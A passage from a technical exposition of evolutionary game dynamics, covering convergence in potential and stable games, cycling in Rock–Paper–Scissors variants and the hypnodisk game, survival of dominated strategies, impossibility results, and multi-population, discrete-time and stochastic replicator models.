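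F_i(x) = ∂f/∂x_i for every strategy i.

Smooth payoffs have a potential exactly when, for every pair of strategies i and j, an extra user of j changes the payoff of i by as much as an extra user of i changes the payoff of j. Under random matching, this symmetry holds if both partners always receive the same payoff, and the potential is then half the average payoff.

By the chain rule, the potential changes at the rate

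df/dt = Σ (∂f/∂x_i) V_i = Σ F_iV_i.

The potential's rate of change along a trajectory is the sum in PC, so under PC the potential rises whenever the population moves. Sandholm concludes from this that every limit point of every trajectory is a rest point if the dynamic is Lipschitz continuous.

Because f is bounded, it rises along any trajectory towards some value f* that it never exceeds. At any limit point y of the trajectory, f equals f*. If y were not a rest point, f would exceed f* after one unit of time on a trajectory starting at y, and on every trajectory starting close enough to y. But the original trajectory comes arbitrarily close to y, so f would eventually exceed f* on it too, which is impossible. So y must be a rest point.

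If the dynamic also satisfies NS, every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. This rules out closed loops and more complicated motion. If the rest points are isolated, every trajectory converges to one of them.

For example, the coordination game with payoffs F = (x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3) has potential f = (x_1² + 2x_2² + 3x_3²)/2 and seven Nash equilibria, one for each possible set of strategies in use.

| Equilibrium | Payoff to strategies in use | Potential | Asymptotically stable under PC and NS? |
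|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3/2 | Yes |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | No |
| (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 | 3/8 | No |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 6/5 | 3/5 | No |
| (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 | 3/11 | No |

Sandholm proves that, under PC and NS, an equilibrium of a potential game is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local maximum of f with no other Nash equilibria nearby. Here only the three corner equilibria are asymptotically stable. The interior equilibrium is the lowest point of f, and the three on the edges are saddles, from which f rises in some directions and falls in others.

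The potential also limits where a population can end up. The line from the first corner to the equilibrium (0, 3/5, 2/5) divides the triangle in two. Since f is convex, it is at most 3/5 on this line. If more than 61% of the population uses strategy 3, f is above 3/5, so the population can never cross the line. The third corner is the only equilibrium on the population's side of the line where f is above 3/5. Every continuous dynamic that satisfies PC and NS therefore takes this population to the third corner.

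In potential games, PC also fills the gap that the previous section left in Claim 4. A strict equilibrium is a strict local maximum of f, because moving a few agents to any other strategy lowers f. Strict equilibria are therefore Lyapunov stable under PC, even without strong positive correlation.

Every two-strategy game has a potential on the line of population states, found by integrating the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential is −c − c²/2, where c is the share of cooperators. It rises as cooperation disappears, even though the average payoff falls. A rising potential means a rising average payoff only in special cases, such as games in which partners always receive the same payoff.

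Road traffic is the best-known application. Martin Beckmann and colleagues analysed it with a potential function in 1956. A driver's payoff is minus the total delay on the chosen route. Routes affect each other only through the roads they share, so the effects are symmetric. The potential is minus the sum, over all roads, of the area under the delay curve up to the current level of traffic.

Suppose one road always takes an hour, while another takes u hours when a share u of drivers use it. The potential is −(1 − u) − u²/2, which rises as drivers switch to the second road, until everyone is on it and every trip takes an hour. An even split would reduce the average trip to 45 minutes. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when delays increase linearly with traffic, total delay at equilibrium is never more than 4/3 of the minimum, and this example reaches that limit. A toll equal to the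 delay each driver imposes on others makes the average payoff before tolls the potential. The delay and toll on the second road then total 2u, and under PC and NS, drivers move to the even split.

### Payoffs that respond with a delay

So far, payoffs have depended only on the current state. In practice they may lag behind it, as when prices take time to adjust, and the potential argument then no longer applies directly. Martins, Certório and Hankins (2024), in *Counterclockwise Dissipativity, Potential Games and Evolutionary Nash Equilibrium Learning*, replace the potential with a condition from control theory. Let p_i(t) be the payoff of strategy i at time t, which may depend on past states. The condition requires a constant α such that, for every path of the population and every time T,

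∫₀ᵀ Σ x_i (dp_i/dt) dt ≥ −α.

The name comes from the area enclosed by a plot of a strategy's payoff against its share. If the plot forms a closed loop, the integral is the area inside it, counted as positive when the loop runs counterclockwise.

When payoffs depend only on the current state, the condition holds exactly for potential games. More generally, Martins and colleagues prove that the population converges to the set of Nash equilibria under any Lipschitz continuous rule that satisfies PC and NS for all possible lists of payoffs. They assume that payoffs stay bounded and approach those of an ordinary population game if the population stops moving. Integrating the sum in PC by parts gives

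∫₀ᵀ Σ V_ip_i dt = Σ x_i(T)p_i(T) − Σ x_i(0)p_i(0) − ∫₀ᵀ Σ x_i (dp_i/dt) dt.

The first two terms on the right are bounded, and the last is at most α. The integrand on the left is never negative, by PC. Because the integrand cannot change abruptly and its integral stays bounded, it must tend to zero. The population therefore slows down, payoffs approach those of the ordinary game, and every limit point is a Nash equilibrium by NS.

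The coordination game above still meets the condition if each payoff follows its current value with a lag, so that dp_i/dt = k_ix_i − p_i with k = (1, 2, 3). Solving for x_i and substituting gives

∫₀ᵀ Σ x_i (dp_i/dt) dt = Σ (1/k_i) [ ∫₀ᵀ (dp_i/dt)² dt + (p_i(T)² − p_i(0)²)/2 ],

which is never below −Σ p_i(0)²/(2k_i). With congestion, payoffs fall as use rises. The squared term then has a minus sign, and the condition fails because the integral falls without limit if the population keeps oscillating. This does not prove that drivers will cycle, since particular rules may still lead them to equilibrium.

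In *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, Jeng and Martins (2026) study a toll to reduce congestion that depends on how current traffic compares with a smoothed average of past traffic. They also strengthen the 2024 theorem, which proved convergence but not stability. For suitable payoff processes, they construct one Lyapunov function that works for every rule that satisfies PC and NS, so a designer does not need to know which rule agents follow. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025) adapts the convergence result to hierarchical decisions.

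Pure imitation violates NS, so these theorems exclude it. They do cover the replicator equation with a small weight on the Smith dynamic.

### Stable games and the limits of Positive Correlation

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study games in which switching is self-defeating. A game is stable if

Σ (y_i − x_i)(F_i(y) − F_i(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

When agents switch strategies in such a game, the payoffs of the strategies they join improve no more than the payoffs of those they leave. Examples include Hawk–Dove, road congestion, two-player zero-sum games, and Rock–Paper–Scissors when a win adds at least as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts. Wars of attrition, in which two rivals lose payoff the longer they wait for a prize, until one gives up, also qualify. Sandholm later renamed these games contractive.

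Let x* be a Nash equilibrium of a stable game. At every other state y,

Σ (y_i − x*_i)F_i(y) ≤ Σ (y_i − x*_i)F_i(x*) ≤ 0,

where the first inequality holds because the game is stable and the second because x* is Nash. The payoff vector at y therefore makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction to equilibrium. But PC only keeps the velocity within 90 degrees of the payoff vector, so the population can still move away from equilibrium.

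Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a dynamic that does so in Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes. Agents follow the rule behind the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic, except that they rarely switch to a strategy if the one it beats is also doing well. For a small number ε, the rate of switching to a strategy is multiplied by ε² when the beaten strategy's excess payoff is above ε.

Suppose that 10% of agents play Rock, 30% Paper and 60% Scissors. Rock earns 0.3, Scissors 0.2 and Paper −0.5, for an average of zero. Under BNN, agents switch to Rock at rate 0.3 and to Scissors at rate 0.2, which moves the population closer to the even split. With ε = 0.05, they switch to Rock at a rate of only 0.00075, because Scissors also earns more than average. They keep switching to Scissors even though Rock earns more, and the population moves away from the even split.

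This rule satisfies PC and NS, because agents still switch only to strategies with positive excess payoffs. But for ε below 1/10, populations enter closed loops from many starting points.

Convergence returns if the switch rates are themselves the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs. BNN meets this condition with the function

Γ = ½ Σ ([F_i − F̄]_+)².

Under BNN, the rate of change of Γ is the sum of two terms. The first is Σ V_i (dF_i/dt), which is never positive in a stable game. The second is minus the product of the total switch rate and the sum in PC, and this term is negative away from equilibrium. Γ therefore falls until the population reaches the set of Nash equilibria. The constructed rule has no such function, because the rate of switching to Rock depends on the payoff of Scissors, but the rate of switching to Scissors does not depend on the payoff of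 Rock.

Hofbauer and Sandholm find a separate Lyapunov function for each of the best response, logit and Smith dynamics. All three converge in stable games, though logit converges to an approximate equilibrium. The replicator equation is guaranteed to converge only when the inequality that defines a stable game is strict. Stable games therefore have no single Lyapunov function that works for every dynamic satisfying PC, unlike potential games, where the potential does.

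### Rock–Paper–Scissors with costly losses

If a win in Rock–Paper–Scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −2, the game is no longer stable. The even split remains the only Nash equilibrium, but Sandholm's plots show populations cycling under all five standard dynamics. Under the replicator equation they spiral out towards the edges of the triangle, as in Hofbauer and Sigmund's earlier example. Under the best response, logit, BNN and Smith dynamics they approach a closed loop in the interior.

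The best response loop is a triangle. At one of its corners, 4/7 of the population plays Rock, 1/7 Paper and 2/7 Scissors. Rock and Paper then both earn 0, Scissors earns −1, and agents are about to switch from Rock to Paper. The strategies exchange roles at the other two corners, so each strategy's share swings between 1/7 and 4/7.

The population does not suffer from missing equilibrium. Whenever two agents use different strategies, their payoffs sum to −1, so the average payoff is

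F̄ = −(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1).

The average payoff is lowest, at −1/3, at the equilibrium, where the population is split evenly among the strategies. A population that cycles around the equilibrium therefore always earns more on average than one that stays there.

For the logit, BNN and Smith dynamics, the proof of cycling uses the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. On a two-dimensional surface such as the triangle of states, a trajectory that stays in a closed region without rest points either approaches a closed loop or is already on one. The even split repels nearby trajectories under these dynamics, so the theorem can be applied to the triangle with a small region around the even split removed.

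### The hypnodisk game

Some other dynamics with PC converge to the even split in costly-loss Rock–Paper–Scissors. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, therefore constructed a single game, the hypnodisk game, in which every continuous dynamic with PC and NS must cycle.

It has three strategies. Draw two circles around the even split x*, both inside the triangle of states, with radii r and R. The payoffs depend on the distance from x*:

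- Inside the inner circle, each strategy earns its own share, F_i = x_i, so popular strategies earn more.
- Outside the outer circle, each strategy earns F_i = 2/3 − x_i, so rare strategies earn more.
- In the ring between the circles, the projected payoff vector turns gradually from pointing away from x* to pointing towards it.

In the ring, the payoffs are

F_1(x) = 1/3 + cos θ (x_1 − 1/3) + (sin θ/√3)(x_2 − x_3),

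and similarly for the other strategies in cyclic order. The angle θ increases steadily from 0 degrees at the inner circle to 180 degrees at the outer one. Halfway across, θ is 90 degrees and F_1 = 1/3 + (x_2 − x_3)/√3. Strategy 1 then gains from users of strategy 2 and loses from users of strategy 3, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes.

Inside the inner circle, the game has the potential ½ Σ x_i², which increases with distance from x*. Under PC and NS, every population that does not start at x* therefore leaves this circle. Outside the outer circle, the potential is −½ Σ x_i², up to a constant, so populations move inwards. Every trajectory except the constant one at x* thus enters the ring and stays there.

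In the ring, the projected payoff vector has been rotated without being shortened, so the three payoffs are never all equal and the ring contains no Nash equilibria. By NS it contains no rest points either, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem every trajectory in the ring approaches a closed loop.

Claims 1 to 4 all hold here, but little follows from them, because the game has no strict equilibrium, its only Nash equilibrium is unstable, and the only trajectory that converges is the stationary one.

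The construction needs nonlinear payoffs, which are common in traffic models but do not arise from random matching. Hofbauer and Sandholm also discuss a matching game with four strategies, due to Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels. Its payoff rows are (0, 0, −1, ε), (ε, 0, 0, −1), (−1, ε, 0, 0) and (0, −1, ε, 0). When ε = 0, this is a potential game whose potential function, f = −(x_1x_3 + x_2x_4), is highest along a loop of four edges. Most populations approach this loop. When ε is positive but small enough, they still end up near it, even though the only Nash equilibrium is now the even four-way split. How small ε must be depends on the dynamic, whereas the same hypnodisk game works for all the dynamics.

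With four or more strategies, the states no longer lie in a plane and motion can be chaotic. Sandholm plots the replicator equation for payoff rows (0, −12, 0, 22), (20, 0, 0, −10), (−21, −4, 0, 35) and (10, −2, 2, 0), starting from shares of 24%, 26%, 25% and 25%. The population circles the state of equal shares irregularly, and the share of strategy 3 rises above 60% on some circuits but stays below 40% on others. Trajectories that start close together separate exponentially, so a small error in measuring the current state soon makes prediction impossible.

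### Dominated strategies that survive

If an interior trajectory converges to a Nash equilibrium, strictly dominated strategies die out, but they can survive if the trajectory cycles. Hofbauer and Sandholm show this by adding a fourth strategy, Twin, to costly-loss Rock–Paper–Scissors. In the first step of their construction, Twin is an exact copy of Scissors. Under the Smith dynamic, agents switch to Scissors and Twin at equal rates, but whichever of the two has more users also loses more. Their shares therefore become equal, and the population cycles with both in use.

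Lowering Twin's payoff by a small amount d at every state makes Scissors strictly dominate it. By continuity, the closed loop shifts only slightly, and Twin survives. Agents leaving Rock or Paper compare Twin's payoff with their current one, and Twin's is higher during part of each cycle.

Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the largest handicap d at which Twin keeps returning to a given share of the population. For comparison, the payoffs in the original game are −2, 0 and 1.

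| Share that Twin keeps reaching | Largest handicap under Smith | Largest handicap under BNN |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| At least 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| At least 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Twin does better under Smith because agents with very low payoffs will switch to a strategy that earns less than average, which they never do under BNN.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that for every continuous dynamic satisfying PC, NS and a condition called innovation, some game has a strictly dominated strategy that survives from most starting points. Innovation requires an unused strategy to gain users if it is a best response and the population is not at a Nash equilibrium.

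The proof adds a twin of one strategy to the hypnodisk game. If the twin died out, the population would still circle through states where the original strategy is best. An exact twin is also best there, so innovation would bring it back. As before, this still holds if the twin's payoff is lowered by a small enough amount.

The replicator equation eliminates Twin, as does every convex monotonic dynamic, but this depends on imitation being the only way to switch strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine the replicator equation, weighted 90%, with the Smith dynamic, weighted 10%, in a version of the game where a loss has a payoff of −1.1. Twin then survives even when its payoffs are slightly reduced. Letting agents compare payoffs directly restores Claims 2 and 3, as earlier sections explained, but it also allows dominated strategies to persist when the population cycles.

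Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, attribute the difference to how a rule treats rare strategies. Direct comparison favours them, because agents are as likely to consider a rare strategy as a common one, but standard imitation does not. Dominated strategies can also survive under some reasonable imitation rules that favour either rare or frequent strategies.

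Agents who see only current payoffs may never learn that a strategy is dominated. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that an agent who knew this would avoid the strategy, but they point out that recognising domination requires comparing two strategies at every possible state, which is a lot to expect in a large game.

### When every equilibrium strategy dies out

Correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium, so one might hope that it describes populations that cycle. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to use, and nobody can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium, and there are often many other correlated equilibria. The average behaviour of some learning processes also approaches the set of correlated equilibria over time.

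Viossat (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, rules out this hope for many evolutionary dynamics. One game in his family is

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Strategy 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

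The first three strategies form a Rock–Paper–Scissors game in which losing lowers a player's payoff more than winning raises it. Strategy 4 always earns 0.1 more than an even mixture of them. In the only correlated equilibrium, everyone uses strategy 4.

If the population follows the replicator equation from a state where strategy 4 is rare and one of the other three is almost absent, it cycles past the first three corners, spending longer near each one than the last. When almost everyone uses strategy 1, users of strategy 1 earn about 0 and users of strategy 4 earn −0.2. The same happens at the other two corners, so strategy 4 dies out. No correlated equilibrium uses any of the surviving strategies, so even averages over time cannot approach such an equilibrium.

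Claim 4 still holds, because the state in which everyone plays strategy 4 is a strict equilibrium and attracts nearby states. But Viossat notes that under the replicator and best response dynamics, with suitable payoffs, strategy 4 can die out from all but a small part of the state space.

He proves that strategy 4 can also die out under BNN, under every sufficiently smooth payoff monotonic dynamic, and under dynamics in which strategies that earn less than average always shrink. The payoffs may need to be adjusted for each dynamic, but the result then holds for all nearby games, so it does not depend on exact ties.

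### Impossibility for every dynamic

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no continuous dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, even if the dynamic doesn't depend on payoffs. The earlier examples each concern a particular class of dynamics, while this theorem covers all deterministic dynamics that are continuous and in which the current state alone determines future motion.

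It uses a demanding definition of convergence. A state is chain recurrent if the population can leave it and return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Convergence means that the chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria. The circle in the first section fails this test, because a tiny nudge past θ = 0 sends the population all the way round again, which makes every state chain recurrent. The definition matters because some dynamics do converge in the ordinary sense for the game in the proof, as *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) notes.

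That game is Kohlberg and Mertens's game whose equilibria form a closed loop. The index theorem in the previous section ruled out asymptotic stability of the loop only for a narrower class of dynamics.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove this by contradiction in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. If the equilibria were the only chain recurrent states, the loop would be stable and attract every trajectory, so the flow would gradually squeeze the whole state space towards it. But the loop has a hole, and a continuous flow cannot create a hole in a state space that has none. Some trajectories must therefore stay away from the loop forever.

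Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are rare because almost any small change in payoffs breaks the loop. Milionis and colleagues therefore also prove a result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by switching strategies. For a set of games with positive measure, no dynamic converges to these approximate equilibria either. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this holds for an allowed gain of up to about 0.09.

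For exact equilibria, the theorem does not apply to nondegenerate games. These games have finitely many equilibria, so one can pick an equilibrium z and let every state move straight towards it, slowing to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. This is a poor model of behaviour, because agents would have to know the equilibrium in advance. It can also violate PC, as it does in costly-loss Rock–Paper–Scissors when z is the even split. At every other state, newcomers divided evenly among the three strategies would earn less than the population average.

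Biggar and colleagues prove that such dynamics are also intractable unless the complexity classes P and PPAD are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The velocity at a state gives a line that passes through z, and they found a fast method for locating equilibria on a given line. If one could also compute the velocity quickly, one could find Nash equilibria quickly, which would imply that P = PPAD. They obtain similar results for two other families of dynamics, and conjecture more generally that no dynamic with a quickly computable velocity converges in every nondegenerate game unless P = PPAD.

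## Several populations, discrete time and random shocks

So far, all agents have belonged to a single population, time has been continuous, and growth has depended only on payoffs. Most of the folk theorem still holds in some form when one of these assumptions changes, but mixed equilibria often lose their stability.

### One inequality for each population

Buyers do not copy sellers, and parasites do not inherit behaviour from their hosts. A model of such interactions needs a separate population for each role, with shares that sum to one within each. Write x_i^p for the share of population p that uses strategy i, and F_i^p and V_i^p for that strategy's payoff and growth rate. Positive Correlation (PC) then requires, for each population p,

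if V^p(x) ≠ 0, then Σ_i V_i^p F_i^p > 0.

Claim 1 follows as before.

The standard multi-population replicator equation, which Peter Taylor proposed in 1979, compares each strategy with the average in its own population:

dx_i^p/dt = x_i^p (F_i^p − F̄^p).

It satisfies PC because each population's sum is the variance of payoffs within that population. Claims 2 to 4 also hold, with almost the same proofs.

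Suppose that each encounter involves one member of each population. The main difference from a single population is then that members of the same population never meet, so a population's payoffs depend only on what the other populations do. The results below rely on this assumption, so they do not cover, for example, commuters from two towns who slow down their own neighbours as well as those from the other town.

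### Why only strict equilibria resist mutants

In the one-population Hawk–Dove game, the even split is evolutionarily stable because extra Hawks meet each other and do badly. If owners of a territory form one population and intruders another, extra Hawks among the owners change only the intruders' payoffs. Owners who play Hawk still earn as much as owners who play Dove, so selection doesn't reduce their number.

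The same reasoning applies to every mixed equilibrium. Under one definition, a state x is evolutionarily stable if, after a small enough fraction of each population switches to any other mix y, the old mix earns more than the new one in at least one population. If some population has an alternative that ties with its current mix, mutants in that population alone can adopt it. They earn the same as everyone else in their population, however many of them there are, and the other populations have not changed. No old mix earns more than its replacement, so x is not evolutionarily stable. In an evolutionarily stable state, therefore, no population has a tied alternative, so the state is a strict equilibrium. Conversely, every strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, as in a single population.

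The replicator equation leads to the same conclusion. Let x be the share of Hawks among owners and y their share among intruders. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If the two shares start equal, they stay equal and both tend to one half, as in a single population. But near the even split, any difference between them grows at a rate of 1/2. If 51% of owners and 49% of intruders start as Hawks, 99% of owners and 1% of intruders are Hawks after about 11 units of time. The populations end up at one of two strict equilibria, in which one side fights and the other yields.

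*The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) states the general result that, under the standard multi-population replicator equation, a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Claim 4 gives one direction, and the other takes two steps to prove.

The first step rules out mixed states. Within a population, the logarithm of the ratio of two shares changes at the rate

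d/dt ln(x_i^p/x_j^p) = F_i^p − F_j^p.

The right-hand side depends only on the other populations. If we use these logarithms as coordinates, no coordinate's speed depends on that coordinate itself, so the motion preserves volume by Liouville's theorem. A small cloud of starting points around an asymptotically stable state would have to shrink to a point, which is impossible if its volume is preserved. If some strategies are missing, the same argument applies to the ones in use. At an asymptotically stable state, each population therefore uses only one strategy.

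If such a pure state is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, some population has an unused strategy that earns the same payoff as the one in use. If a few of its members switch to that strategy and nothing else changes, the two payoffs remain equal, and the population stays at the new mix instead of returning to the pure state.

Equilibria that are not strict can still be limits of interior trajectories. Suppose that firms in one population decide whether to enter a market, and monopolists in another decide whether to fight or yield. A firm earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the monopolist yields, and 0 if it enters and the monopolist fights. After an entry, a monopolist earns 2 from yielding and 0 from fighting. Without an entry, both strategies earn the monopolist 4. If a share x of firms enter and a share y of monopolists would yield, then

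dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = 2xy(1 − y).

If both shares start at 10%, entry dies out while 87% of monopolists would still fight. The limit is a Nash equilibrium, as Claim 3 requires, even though fighting never earns more than yielding and sometimes earns less. Once nobody enters, being willing to fight no longer lowers a monopolist's payoff. A small shift towards yielding would therefore not reverse itself, so this state is not asymptotically stable.

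### Two replicator equations on Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing evenly. If x and y are the shares showing heads in the two populations, the standard replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

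The product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, because the proportional rates of change of x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) cancel. Every interior trajectory except the equilibrium is a closed loop, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

John Maynard Smith used another version in 1982, which divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff:

dx_i^p/dt = x_i^p (F_i^p − F̄^p)/F̄^p.

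In a single population this changes only the speed of motion. With several populations it also changes the direction, because each population divides by a different average. Payoffs must be positive, so add 1 + c to every payoff in Matching Pennies, where c is positive. With m = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), the average payoffs are 1 + c + m and 1 + c − m, and P now changes at the proportional rate

2m/(1 + c − m) − 2m/(1 + c + m) = 4m²/((1 + c)² − m²).

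This is positive except on the lines x = 1/2 and y = 1/2, which trajectories cross without stopping. P therefore rises towards its maximum, and the populations spiral slowly into the equilibrium. If c is 0.1 and the populations start at a distance of 0.1 from equilibrium, halving that distance takes roughly 180 units of time, or about 26 circuits. A larger c makes convergence even slower.

Multiplying by the average payoffs instead of dividing by them makes P fall at the proportional rate 4m², and the populations spiral outwards to the edges of the square of states, where there is no Nash equilibrium. All three equations satisfy PC in each population, because each multiplies a population's replicator velocity by a positive number. PC therefore does not determine what happens in Matching Pennies.

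### Stable faces

If a game has no strict equilibrium, or if different equations give different results for its mixed equilibria, one can still ask which sets of strategies the populations will keep using. The states in which each population uses only strategies from a chosen set form a face of the state space, such as a corner, an edge or the whole space. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, characterised the faces that are asymptotically stable under every dynamic in a broad class that includes the payoff-positive ones.

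Their criterion is that the chosen strategies are closed under weakly better replies, meaning that at every state in the face they include every strategy that earns at least its population's average. Outside strategies then earn less than average throughout the face and, by continuity, close to it. Under a payoff-positive dynamic their shares shrink exponentially, so nearby populations converge to the face. If the criterion fails, at some corner of the face an outside strategy earns at least as much as the one its population is using. Along the edge from that corner to the outside strategy, its users never earn less than average, so they do not die out.

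When each population has only one chosen strategy, the criterion is the definition of a strict equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, only the whole square satisfies the criterion. In the entry game, suppose we start with firms that stay out and monopolists that fight. Yielding earns as much as fighting there, so we must include yielding. Entering earns more than staying out when all monopolists yield, so we must include entering too, which gives the whole space. The only smaller face that satisfies the criterion is the strict equilibrium in which firms enter and monopolists yield.

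A variant of a signalling game by David Kreps has a stable face larger than a point but smaller than the whole space. An owner is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and claims to an intruder to be one or the other. The intruder then retreats or fights. The owner loses 10 by lying and 20 if the intruder fights. The intruder gains 10 from fighting a weak owner and loses 10 from fighting a strong one. In the stable face, each owner either always claims to be strong or tells the truth, and each intruder either always retreats or retreats only from owners who claim to be strong.

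The mix can keep changing within this face. When all owners claim to be strong, both kinds of intruder earn the same, so small shocks can change their shares. If more than half of intruders come to always retreat, honest owners earn more than those who always claim strength, so honesty spreads. Admissions of weakness then become common enough for intruders to gain by acting on them. The theorem predicts that strategies outside the face die out, but not which mix within it will prevail.

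Ritzberger and Weibull also showed that every face they identify contains a strategically stable set of Nash equilibria. The populations need not converge to this set. In Matching Pennies, for example, the inescapable face is the entire state space.

### Learning without knowing others' payoffs

Under all of these equations, each population's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the payoff functions of the others. Hart and Mas-Colell call such dynamics uncoupled in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003). They proved that no smooth uncoupled dynamic makes the Nash equilibrium stable in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Stability here means that all eigenvalues of the linearised equation have negative real parts, so small disturbances die away exponentially.

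Their example with finitely many strategies is James Jordan's three-player game, also known as Mismatching Pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for differing from player 2 and 0 for matching, and the same payoffs apply to player 2 against player 3 and player 3 against player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three play heads and tails with probability 1/2 each.

Now change player 3's payoff for showing heads against tails from 1 to a number a close to 1. Player 3 is willing to mix only if player 1 shows heads with probability

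y = a/(1 + a),

so the equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2). A dynamic that leads to equilibrium in this new game must be at rest there. In particular, player 1 must not move. But player 1's own payoffs are the same as before, and an uncoupled rule does not respond to player 3's payoffs. So player 1 must not move at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game either.

This holds for every y close to 1/2, so in the original game a small change in player 1's strategy at the equilibrium has no effect on player 1's own velocity. The same is true of the other two players, so the diagonal entries of the linearised equation's matrix are all zero. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. The dynamic therefore cannot make this equilibrium stable in the required sense.

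Under the standard replicator equation, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and (1 ± i√3)/4, which sum to zero. Because the complex pair has a positive real part of 1/4, most small deviations grow, doubling about every 2.8 units of time as the populations spiral away from equilibrium.

The argument assumes nothing about whether players try to raise their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that the obstacle is missing information, so replacing PC with a stronger condition on behaviour would not remove it. Uncoupled dynamics can still reach equilibrium in restricted families such as two-player zero-sum games, where players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own.

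Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that, in repeated play, players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can also reach a pure Nash equilibrium almost surely, if one exists.

Bauer and colleagues instead add mutation to the multi-population replicator equation:

dx_i^p/dt = x_i^p (F_i^p − F̄^p) + M(c_i^p − x_i^p),

where M is the mutation rate and c^p is the mix of strategies that mutants adopt. If mutants choose evenly in Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium change from ±i to −M ± i, so any positive mutation rate makes it asymptotically stable. In Mismatching Pennies, the same mutation reduces the troublesome real part only from 1/4 to 1/4 − M, so a low mutation rate is not enough. As with the random inflow of agents discussed earlier, the rest points are generally only close to Nash equilibria.

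### Separate generations

Many insects and annual plants reproduce once a year and then die, so their populations change in steps. Suppose that each user of strategy i leaves F_i + C offspring, where C is large enough to make all these numbers positive. In a single population, the next generation's shares are

x_i′ = x_i (F_i + C)/(F̄ + C).

All four claims still hold, and the earlier proofs need little change. A share that grew or shrank exponentially in those proofs now changes by at least a fixed proportion in each generation.

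Other stability results do change. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes, the average payoff is zero, so one generation multiplies the product x_1x_2x_3 by

(F_1 + C)(F_2 + C)(F_3 + C)/C³.

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of three positive numbers is at most the cube of their average. Since the three payoffs sum to zero, the average of the three factors in the numerator is C, so the expression is at most 1. It equals 1 only if all three payoffs are equal, and when the population uses all three strategies, this happens only at the even split. From every other interior state, the product of the three population shares falls in each generation, and the population moves towards the edges of the triangle.

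The even split is Lyapunov stable in continuous time but unstable in this discrete-time model. Each generation moves the population in a straight line along the replicator velocity, which is tangent to a closed loop of the continuous equation, so the step ends outside the loop. If C = 2, small deviations from the even split grow by about 4% per generation. If C = 10, each generation changes the shares less, and deviations grow by about 0.17% per generation, or 20% per circuit around the even split.

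Even an evolutionarily stable state (ESS) can become unstable in discrete time. If the payoff is 1.1 for a win and still −1 for a loss, the even split is an ESS and attracts nearby populations in continuous time. With separate generations, it attracts them only if C exceeds 11. If C = 2, deviations from the even split grow by about 3.6% per generation. The version of Claim 4 for ESSs therefore fails in discrete time unless selection is weak enough, although the change in shares still correlates positively with payoffs at every step.

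Some discrete-time models do converge. Saburov (2021), in *On replicator equations with nonlinear payoff functions defined by the Ricker models*, multiplies each share by 1 + F_i − F̄ and takes payoffs from the Ricker model of fish stocks. If a strategy's payoff rises with its own share, the strategies most common at the start drive out the rest. Reversing the sign of the payoffs makes common strategies do worse, and all strategies present at the start then survive.

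### Random shocks

Weather or disease may affect all users of a strategy at once, and such shocks do not average out in a large population. Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris modelled them in 1992 by adding noise to each strategy's reproduction. If Z_i is the number of agents using strategy i, then

dZ_i = Z_i (F_i dt + σ_i dW_i),

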